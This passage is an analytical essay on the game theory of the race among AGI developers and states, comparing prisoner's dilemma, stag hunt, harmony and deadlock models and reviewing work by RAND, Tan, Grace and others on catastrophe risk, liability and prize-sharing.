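The last row extends the example in which a developer's restraint lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. If the rival's restraint would lower it by another two points, to 16%, joint restraint is worth about −11.8 to each developer, slightly better than the −12 from joint racing. But each developer's restraint lowers its own payoff by about 2, so restraint is the better choice under evidential theory only if the two are almost certain to choose alike.

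Under causal theory, racing is the right choice in all three games, whatever c is, because racing dominates in each and the developer's choice does not affect what the rival does. In Lewis's game, "racing" means taking the $1,000.

Two AGI developers are not necessarily 78% alike in this sense just because they are similar companies that usually do similar things. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* shows why, using an example from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was wrong, but the logic is useful. In Jeffrey's version, smokers who don't know whether they have the gene have a 9.3% chance of cancer if they continue smoking and a 2.5% chance if they quit. But whether or not they quit, the chance is 20% for smokers who know they have the gene and 1% for those who know they don't. Once smokers know whether they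 have the gene, their decision is no further evidence about whether they will get cancer.

Competing developers face similar investors and hear the same news about AI progress. These shared pressures act something like a shared gene, and could make the developers' choices match most of the time. But a developer that already knows how strong the pressures are can use them to predict what its rival will do. Its own decision is further evidence of the rival's choice only if both companies weigh the pressures in the same way, and nobody has measured whether they do. It seems unlikely that two separately run companies would still match 78% of the time after allowing for everything the developer already knows.

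Restraint of this kind is also unstable. In the 1983 second edition of his book, Jeffrey added a test he called ratifiability, which requires that an act still look best to someone who supposes they have chosen it. Holding back in a prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because a developer that has settled on restraint, and so expects its rival to hold back, will see that it would do better by racing. Jeffrey later gave up this approach and decided that Newcomb problems are not real decisions, because the player's choice is too much the product of whatever the predictor has detected.

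Other philosophers dispute the comparison with Newcomb's problem. *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward, 2006) rejects it, and *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel, 1991) accepts it for only some prisoner's dilemmas. Leslie (1991) instead accepts the comparison and goes further than Lewis. He imagines an exact double in another half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone if he does. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and thinks it is as effective as real causation. He may be right about exact doubles, but AGI developers don't have them.

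Hurley's (1991) explanation in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action* fits companies better. She suggests that people are drawn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by what they could bring about together, and that evidence about the other player has little to do with it. Unlike Lewis's two people, developers can talk to each other, make agreements and watch what their rivals do. If one developer visibly holds back and this persuades another to do the same, the first developer's restraint has caused the total risk to fall, which counts in favour of restraint under both decision theories.

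## When two developers face a prisoner's dilemma and when a stag hunt

If a developer holds back in the hope that its rival will follow, the rival would take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) but not in a stag hunt (R > T). The two games are otherwise alike, so the dispute over which one the AGI race resembles is about whether a developer would still race if it knew its rival was holding back.

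Two simple models give different formulas for when two developers face a prisoner's dilemma and when they face a stag hunt. In one model, no one builds AGI if both developers pause, while in the other, someone builds it whatever the two do.

### If a pause means no AGI

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models two sides that each either build AGI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes, so R = 0. If both build, each has an even chance of arriving first. Only the first AGI matters, so the probability of catastrophe, q, is the same whether one side builds or both do. The other payoffs are:

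- T = (1 − q)W − qK
- S = (1 − q)L − qK
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qK

Building alone is no longer worthwhile when T falls below zero, which happens when qK > (1 − q)W, or equivalently when q > W/(W + K). The essay assumes that the winner gains what the loser loses (L = −W). Under that assumption, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below this cutoff and a stag hunt when q is above it.

| Cost of catastrophe | The game becomes a stag hunt if q is above |
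|---|---|
| **K = W** | 50% |
| **K = 9W** | 10% |
| **K = 99W** | 1% |

With W = 10, L = −10 and K = 90, the payoffs on either side of the 10% cutoff are:

| Probability of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **20%** | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The cutoff is the threshold from the wager for safety, (W − H)/(W + K), with H, the payoff for holding back, set to zero. A developer whose rival has paused faces the same bet as a developer with no rival.

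The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued in a 2026 post on X that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a side that pauses while its rival secretly succeeds cannot retaliate.

But L does not appear in the cutoff, because a developer can lose only if its rival builds, and the cutoff compares two cases in which the rival doesn't build. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Ash's 50% is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. Ash's worry still matters, because a terrible L makes it more dangerous to trust a rival that might cheat.

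The essay distinguishes two nuclear games. In the first, a country pays 1 to build weapons and can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country that builds alone gets 1 and its unarmed rival gets −2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, both countries can retaliate, and each decides whether to strike. A country gets 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it strikes alone, −4 if both strike and −5 if only the other strikes. This is a stag hunt, because a country does best not to strike if the other won't. A dangerous AGI race is more like the second game, except that the harm comes from the builder's own AGI instead of an enemy's retaliation.

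The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is enough to make the game a stag hunt if a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The author calls this ratio conservative because a catastrophe would probably mean extinction. But one reader objected that fast progress could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. With the life expectancies from Bostrom's simplest model, the risk cutoff for a stag hunt is about 97.1%, so a developer who reasoned this way would build alone at any risk below that.

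The model also depends heavily on the assumption that the two developers can prevent AGI by both pausing. Suppose instead that if both pause, a third developer builds AGI with probability z, and that its AGI would be as dangerous as the rival's and its victory as unwelcome. In the 20% example, joint restraint is then worth −26z instead of 0. Building alone is worth −10, so it becomes the better choice once z is above 38%, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. L now matters because a developer can lose even if its rival keeps the agreement. If the third developer's success were worth 2 instead of −10, the threshold for z would rise to 61%.

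### If somebody always builds AGI

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, once, without knowing what the other has chosen. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration costs both countries c, and the cost is the same whether one of them accelerates or both do. This gives:

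- R = (W + L)/2
- T = (1 − x)W + xL − c
- S = xW + (1 − x)L − c
- P = (W + L)/2 − c

Subtracting R from T gives (½ − x)(W − L) − c, where c is the harm from catastrophe. The first term is the first-mover gain, the extra payoff a country expects, before subtracting c, if it races while its rival holds back. Doing so raises its chance of being first by ½ − x, and being first is worth W − L more than being second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the first-mover gain is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

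If W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.3, the first-mover gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. These are one country's payoffs when acceleration costs 1 and when it costs 3:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **c = 1: the country holds back** | 6 | 3.4 |
| **c = 1: the country races** | 6.6 | 5 |
| **c = 3: the country holds back** | 6 | 1.4 |
| **c = 3: the country races** | 4.6 | 3 |

One can read c as the size of a catastrophe multiplied by the extra risk that acceleration brings. When c is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, but when c is 3, each country does best to match the other. If a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at an extra risk of 1.6%. If it lowers each payoff by 10, the change comes at 16%.

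This threshold depends on L because a country can now come second even when both hold back. Each then has a 50% chance of ending up with L, and a country that races alone cuts its chance to 30%. If second place were worth −10 instead of 2, the first-mover gain would rise from 1.6 to 4, and the game with c = 3 would become a prisoner's dilemma. A better second place has the opposite effect, which is the argument for sharing the winnings. Lowering L to −10 would not change the cutoff in the build-or-pause model.

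Two people can agree about how bad losing would be and still disagree about which game they face, because one of them thinks AGI is inevitable. Ash says there is "no pause button". If that is right, Ash needs a model closer to RAND's, in which fear of losing matters.

Despite its title, the RAND study doesn't show that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives no estimates of W, L, x or c. The study predicts that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a common understanding of the risks. This is a judgement about what governments believe, and the model would fit the opposite judgement equally well.

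The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks. If they don't, one country's optimism can be enough to make both race. Suppose one puts the harm from acceleration at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The optimist will race whatever the other does. The pessimist would prefer joint restraint, but if it can see that the optimist will race, it does best to race too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1.4.

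### When deadlock and harmony appear

In a deadlock, both sides would rather race together than hold back together. This can't happen in RAND's model, where the payoff from joint racing is lower than the payoff from joint restraint by c. It can happen in the build-or-pause model if losing is not as bad as winning is good. A developer who expects to benefit from a rival's AGI has less reason to want it stopped. With W = 10, L = 2 and K = 10, two builders each expect more than 0 when q is below 37.5%. The game is a deadlock up to that point, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 50%, and a stag hunt above 50%.

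*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race between companies in which each round is a deadlock, with payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe work earns more in every round, even when both companies do it, but a company that works unsafely accumulates risk. Over the whole race, two companies that always work safely can expect 59 each, while two that never do can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk they have accumulated by the end. Joint safety is better once p is above about 13%. Managers who look only at the next round might see no reason for an agreement that would benefit both companies in the long run.

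Delay itself might also be dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. Joint restraint prolongs that period, so if the period is the more dangerous of the two, R is lower and deadlock is more likely.

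Harmony requires holding back to be the better choice even against a rival that races. Grace shows how this can happen with three games. In her "arms race", a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so each side loses 10 and a builder loses 1 more. The third game mixes these, with a 50% chance of doom. Building alone is then worth −1, joint building −6, and pausing against a builder −10. This is a stag hunt, in which she says each player wants to do whatever the other is doing.

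With Grace's payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45%, a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and harmony above 90%. Harmony appears because a side that is almost certain to be destroyed by its rival's AGI gains too little from building its own to justify the cost.

Harmony covers a much wider range if the loser's AGI can also cause a catastrophe. In the build-or-pause model with K = 9W and L = −W, suppose a faulty AGI from the loser destroys everyone with probability r, even if the winner's is safe. Racing against a racer reduces the chance of losing but adds a second dangerous system. Holding back is better if r × q exceeds W/K, which is 1/9.

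| Chance that the loser's faulty AGI causes a catastrophe (r) | Harmony if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 1/2 | 22% |
| 1/10 | Never |

If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's, the game is a stag hunt only when the risk is between 10% and 11%, and a developer who puts the risk higher does better to pause whatever the rival does. The essay's assumption that the first AGI determines the outcome therefore makes racing look better. How much better depends on whether a safe first AGI could stop or contain a bad one built soon afterwards, which nobody knows.

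RAND's model produces harmony only if haste makes a country less likely to come first, or if second place is worth more than first. But Abraham and colleagues mention that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Suppose that the second country's acceleration lowers everyone's payoff by a further 2. If lone acceleration lowers payoffs by 3, joint racing is then worth 1, less than the 1.4 from holding back while the other races, and the game is harmony. If lone acceleration lowers payoffs by 1, the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each country does better by racing if the other holds back (6.6 instead of 6), and by holding back if the other races (3.4 instead of 3).

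### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. In RAND's terms, he argues that W − L is enormous for the United States and China. His example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two, possibly even a few months, could be just as decisive. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be removed.

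Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead. On this view, racing now would give it time to be careful later. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain by having it first.

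Alarm alone may not end the race, because both models depend on the size of the danger relative to the prize. If a government comes to believe that W and K are both ten times larger than it had thought, the cutoff W/(W + K) stays the same.

The plan for a long lead is weaker. If American acceleration leads China to accelerate too, the lead doesn't grow, and both countries have less time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, which would make W smaller than he supposes.

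Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper published in June, questions the assumption that a country can choose only its own speed. In Root's game, the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

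Root's result counts less against cooperation than it first seems to, because the basic game leaves out the danger that produces the stag hunt in the other models. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### The case against racing

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the other cities' haste is no evidence that the horses are worth having.

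She is right that behaviour and incentives differ, but the image suits a harmony game better than a stag hunt. In her game with a 50% chance of doom, a developer whose rival is determined to build gets −6 by building and −10 by pausing, so the developer has a reason to build too. She accepts that pausing may not make sense if the rival is going to race anyway. She advises pausing while talking to the rival, in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium.

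Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are concerned mainly with states. They accept that AGI may be feasible soon, and that it would matter greatly for national security who used it to dominate the others. But they doubt that winning would bring such domination, and they deny that rivals are certain to race. They also think the race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs as their argument proceeds:

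| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Joint racing is more dangerous** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Winning may not bring domination** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation has benefits of its own** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The revision for danger leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers only P, the payoff when both countries race. It would have more effect if it also lowered T, the payoff for racing alone, since a country that races alone takes risks too. The revision for domination makes T equal to R, the payoff when both hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant. But a country still loses nothing by racing if the other holds back, and gains by racing if the other races. Only the last revision produces a stag hunt.

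That revision is also the most debatable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5 because cooperation could limit the risks of AI and ease military tension. But those benefits come from successful cooperation, with shared research and checks on compliance. Two countries that merely happen to hold back might get much less. The numbers show only the order of the payoffs. Someone who favours racing could accept most of the argument and still put T above R.

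Their reasons are more convincing than their numbers. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Even if AGI obeyed its owners, they could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war. Domination might require a very large lead, and rivals could prevent one by stealing the leader's model. These considerations all increase the harm from racing or reduce W − L, although nobody can say by how much.

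Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race between states was under way yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between countries. Treating the race as inevitable could therefore start it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still asks whether and to what degree China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. It also reports better prospects for diplomacy since US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

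*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes the hidden premise that losing control of superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. Unlike a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens the state that built it. If that harm is great enough, a purely selfish state should want a moratorium.

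*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a state that raced wins and zero if a state that paused wins. Although the paper is about a moratorium, its formulas assume that one of the states eventually wins even if both pause. A "pause" is therefore a slower and perfectly safe route to superintelligence, so L matters, as it does in RAND's model.

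The paper's formulas give these cutoffs for two equally capable states:

| Conditions | Stag hunt if K is above | Harmony if K is above |
|---|---|---|
| **The loser gets nothing, and speed is a strong advantage** | 1.6W | 8.9W |
| **The loser gets nothing, and speed is a weaker advantage** | 0.8W | 2.2W |
| **The loser gets 30% of W, and speed is a strong advantage** | 0.8W | 5.9W |

Where speed is a strong advantage, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. In the middle row, where the states are less certain what it takes to win, racing while the other pauses raises that chance only to 68%. Harmony is possible because a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely.

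States with unequal capabilities can also face a game that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose that the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, that the loser gets nothing, and that K = 2W. The leader does better to pause even if the other state races, although this cuts its chance of winning to 67%. The trailing state does better to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%, so an appeal to self-interest would persuade only the leader to pause.

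Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost, K, is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But worry among voters and scientists doesn't necessarily change what a government will give up for military advantage, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

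The essay also says that a moratorium becomes the best choice when the expected value of racing turns negative. That is true only if the rival pauses too. In the build-or-pause example with a 20% risk, if the rival races, racing is worth −18 and pausing is worth −26, so racing is still the better choice.

### States and companies

These models differ in who is choosing and in what joint restraint would achieve.

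| Work | Who chooses | What happens if both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | States or companies | Nobody builds AGI |
| Grace | Any two players | Nobody builds AGI |
| Abraham and colleagues | States | One of them builds AGI with less risk |
| Roussel and colleagues | States | One of them builds superintelligence safely |
| Root | States | Both economies grow fastest |
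| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mainly states | They avoid a race and can work together on safety |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Companies | They continue the race safely |

Results about states don't automatically apply to companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government sets the pace for its own firms, so their model leaves out competition between, say, OpenAI and Google. Two companies are also less able than two superpowers to stop AGI by themselves, so z, the chance that a third developer builds it anyway, is higher for them.

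Companies' payoffs can also differ from society's. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that it could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money. W and L might therefore be nearly equal for society, while the gap between them is large enough for the people making the decision to create a prisoner's dilemma.

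But a government can change companies' payoffs. Suppose two companies face RAND's payoffs with c = 1, where racing alone earns 6.6 and joint restraint earns 6. A fine of more than 0.6 for racing would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of more than 1.6 would make holding back the better choice even if the other company raced. No authority could impose such a fine on the United States and China, so they would have to create the penalty themselves.

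## Why a larger shared catastrophe may not stop a race

In the build-or-pause model and in RAND's, a large enough catastrophe makes joint restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In his model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy AGI.

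### How the cost of catastrophe cancels

Tan's two players are states, but the arithmetic works equally well for companies. The game ends when one of them deploys AGI. That player, the leader, pays a cost I that it cannot recover. If the AGI is safe, it creates a prize worth V. The follower gets a share s of the prize and the leader keeps the rest, so W is (1 − s)V and L is sV. If the AGI is catastrophic, each player loses K. The expected payoffs are:

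- Leader: (1 − s)(1 − q)V − qK − I
- Follower: s(1 − q)V − qK

Each player wants to deploy first once leading is worth more than following. Both payoffs contain −qK, so this term drops out when one sets them equal, leaving (1 − s)(1 − q)V − I = s(1 − q)V. Solving for V gives the threshold for deployment:

V* = I/((1 − 2s)(1 − q))

With s = 0, q = 50%, I = 1 and K = 10, the threshold is 1/0.5 = 2. At this threshold, the leader expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −5 and the follower expects −0.5 × 10 = −5. Each would get 0 if nobody deployed.

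A developer with no rival would wait until deployment had a positive expected payoff. That requires V to exceed (I + qK)/((1 − s)(1 − q)), which is 12 in this example. Tan calls the values of V between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", because developers in that range deploy to avoid coming second even though they expect a loss from deploying.

| Cost of catastrophe (K) | Deploys to avoid coming second if V is above | Would deploy without a rival if V is above |
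|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

The region widens as K grows because its upper limit rises while its lower limit stays at 2. A larger K lowers the expected payoff of the same deployment but doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

When the follower gets nothing, any K above zero creates a suicide region. Giving the follower a share can remove it. Tan's condition for when this happens contains an algebraic error. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct condition, which is that the region exists only if K is above Is/((1 − 2s)q). With a 30% share for the follower and the other figures unchanged, K has to be above 1.5 for the region to exist.

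Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and gets a payoff of about 0, so the prize needed to tempt it to strike grows with the harm a nuclear war would do. A developer that refrains from deploying AGI gets −qK, because Tan assumes that its rival will deploy instead.

### What happens if the developer waits

That assumption explains the clash with the other models. Suppose V is 6, inside the suicide region, and that two developers who both try to deploy have equal chances of being the leader. These are one developer's payoffs for two sizes of catastrophe:

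| | The rival waits | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **K = 10: the developer waits** | 0 | −5 |
| **K = 10: the developer deploys** | −3 | −4 |
| **K = 100: the developer waits** | 0 | −50 |
| **K = 100: the developer deploys** | −48 | −49 |

Both games are stag hunts. If the rival deploys, deploying is better by 1 whether K is 10 or 100, which is Tan's result. If the rival waits, waiting is better by 3 when K is 10 and by 48 when K is 100. Tan compares only being first with being second, so he never uses the column in which the rival waits, whereas *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses both columns.

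The game is a stag hunt throughout the suicide region and a prisoner's dilemma above it. If V is 20 and K is 10, a developer gains 4 by deploying alone, so it would break an agreement to wait. If K rises to 100, deploying alone is worth −41, so the developer would keep the agreement. As the suicide region widens, so does the range in which two developers could agree to stop, though Tan presents the widening as bad news.

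Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way and assumes that a rival will accelerate by default.

A larger shared catastrophe may not stop a race if everyone expects somebody to deploy eventually. Suppose K is 10 and V is 6 now but will reach 20 in a few years. At that point, each developer would deploy even if its rival were certain to wait. Knowing this, each wants to deploy shortly before the other, which gives both a reason to move earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until V = 2, where there is no longer any gain from being first. Economists have long applied this kind of reasoning to races to adopt a new technology. But it works only if V will eventually be high enough for a developer to deploy even when its rival is certain to wait. With K = 100, V would have to pass 102. If nobody expects V to get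 that high, the reasoning doesn't apply, so the size of the catastrophe can still matter.

Tan's default is also reasonable when developers cannot see how close their rivals are. He accepts that reliable monitoring would change the result. A developer that knew its rival was years from deployment could ignore the threshold of 2 and wait for 12. But near the end of the race, monitoring might do harm, because a developer that saw its rival about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system first. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. If they are right, Tan's assumption is fairly realistic now, but it would become less realistic if governments built those tools.

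The assumption is weakest when a rival's decision depends on what the developer does. A developer that treats its rival's haste as fixed may then help cause it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how tightly to restrict a technology, where the least careful choice sets the risk for everyone. Every developer taking the maximum risk is always an equilibrium, since care achieves nothing if a rival takes that risk. But more cautious equilibria can also exist, and if developers choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, only the best equilibrium remains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms that can watch and respond to each other.

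### When the risk depends on who deploys

The cost of catastrophe cancels only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. Let q be the risk if the developer deploys and q′ the risk if it waits and its rival deploys. With nothing for the follower, the threshold becomes (I + K(q − q′))/(1 − q), and K is back in the formula. With I = 1 and q = 50%, the thresholds are:

| Risk if the rival deploys instead (q′) | Threshold for V if K = 10 | Threshold for V if K = 100 |
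|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 55% | 1 | Deploys however small the prize |

Tan discusses only the case in the bottom row, where a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. He calls the extra reason to deploy, K(q′ − q), the "saviour premium". It grows with K, so the developers who most fear a catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry to deploy. He cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified racing this way.

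The top row matters as much because Tan assumes that the risk falls the longer developers spend on safety research. If a rival would deploy even a few months later, its system should be somewhat safer. A difference of five percentage points in risk is enough to raise the threshold from 2 to 12 when K is 100. The exact cancellation is therefore a special case. A larger catastrophe can slow a developer down or speed it up, depending on what it believes about its rival.

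A "warning shot" is a disaster bad enough to frighten people but not to end the race. Tan's examples include an AI trading program that sets off a financial crash and a program that balances the electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. He predicts that such an event would change little, because it would mainly persuade developers that K is larger. Developers who trusted their own safety work more than their rivals' would even speed up.

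But developers might also learn from a disaster that catastrophe is more likely than they thought, and this probability, q, does not cancel out. A leader collects the prize only if its AGI is safe, so raising q from 50% to 90% for everyone raises the threshold from 2 to 10. The suicide region would still exist, because a developer without a rival would now wait until V passed 100. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs.

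### Racing for a prize with negative value

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a related result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. In their model of the trade-off between speed and safety, firms in a market above a critical size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below that size.

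In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can make sense. Suppose W and K are both 10, L is 0, and nine firms are already racing, with a 60% chance of catastrophe. A tenth firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −6. If it joins, the risk rises to 61% and it has a one in ten chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.39 × 1 − 0.61 × 10 = −5.71. Joining is slightly better, although even a firm that was certain to win would have an expected payoff of −2.2. Unlike the "doomed anyway" argument, this calculation includes the danger that the firm adds, but it still favours racing because one more firm adds so little danger.

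In the NBER model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, reaches a similar conclusion. Gan assumes that each of N companies counts only 1/N of the danger its speed creates, but all of the resulting increase in its chance of winning. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% as an input from a forecasting group's worked example, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the real danger.

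Polborn found the reverse in his earlier paper, where two rivals are the worst case as long as the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. With many competitors, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins. The least careful developer also sets the risk for everyone in that model, so a developer that becomes the least careful faces all the danger it adds, however many rivals it has. Whether a merger of AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends on whether danger adds up across all of them or comes mostly from the most reckless one.

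In the NBER model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, more computing power or money can lower the risk because firms can spend on safety as well as speed, but in a more crowded market the extra resources raise the risk. A tax on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

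The NBER paper also finds that a firm that can credibly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down, and that a public AGI project focused on safety could have the same effect. Gan is less hopeful about acting alone. If one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to that pace would lower it to 6%.

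### What a company stands to lose

That 6% is the best result for the companies alone. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses, and a society that counted them might well choose to go even more slowly.

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest. The legal scholar Steven Shavell pointed out that parties in this position will ignore any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among small companies selling AI legal advice. Even a very large AGI developer could cause far more damage than it could pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) put OpenAI's value at the time at $300 billion. A company of that value that caused $30 trillion of damage would bear at most 1% of it.

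With a prize of $2 trillion, the build-or-pause model's cutoff for a stag hunt, W/(W + K), rises from about 6% to about 87% when K falls from $30 trillion to $300 billion. A danger that would produce a stag hunt at the higher K can therefore leave two companies in a prisoner's dilemma at the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh, who also count only the firms' lost profits, note that firms could hold back more easily if they took some of society's losses into account.

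Much of an AI company's value also comes from hoped-for future profits. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was about 75 times its annual revenue. A company like this could lose most of its value just by falling behind, so its owners may see little difference between losing the race and a catastrophe.

The people who run the company could lose their lives as well as their shares in it. If a catastrophe would kill them, the cutoff in the build-or-pause model is the highest risk of death they would accept in exchange for winning. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk should pause if the rival has paused and the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, however little the company itself has at stake.

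Physicists faced a choice of this kind during the Second World War, when some feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, reportedly decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn, who tells the story, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

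Leaders who include their own lives in the calculation still won't necessarily choose what is best for everyone, because they share the danger with billions of people who would gain much less from the company's victory. Some may also hope that AGI will extend their lives, which raises W along with K. And if they are sure that a rival will otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, their deaths cancel out of Tan's comparison just as money does.

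### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to restore the deterrent. One is a penalty M that falls only on the leader. Because M isn't in the follower's payoff, it doesn't cancel, and the threshold for deployment becomes (I + qM)/((1 − 2s)(1 − q)).

Tan sets the penalty at M = 2K so that the leader accounts for both players' losses. With K = 10 and nothing for the follower, a penalty of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22, the point at which deployment breaks even for the two players together. This penalty omits everyone else's losses, so if the rest of the world would lose a further 1,000, it would have to be 1,020.

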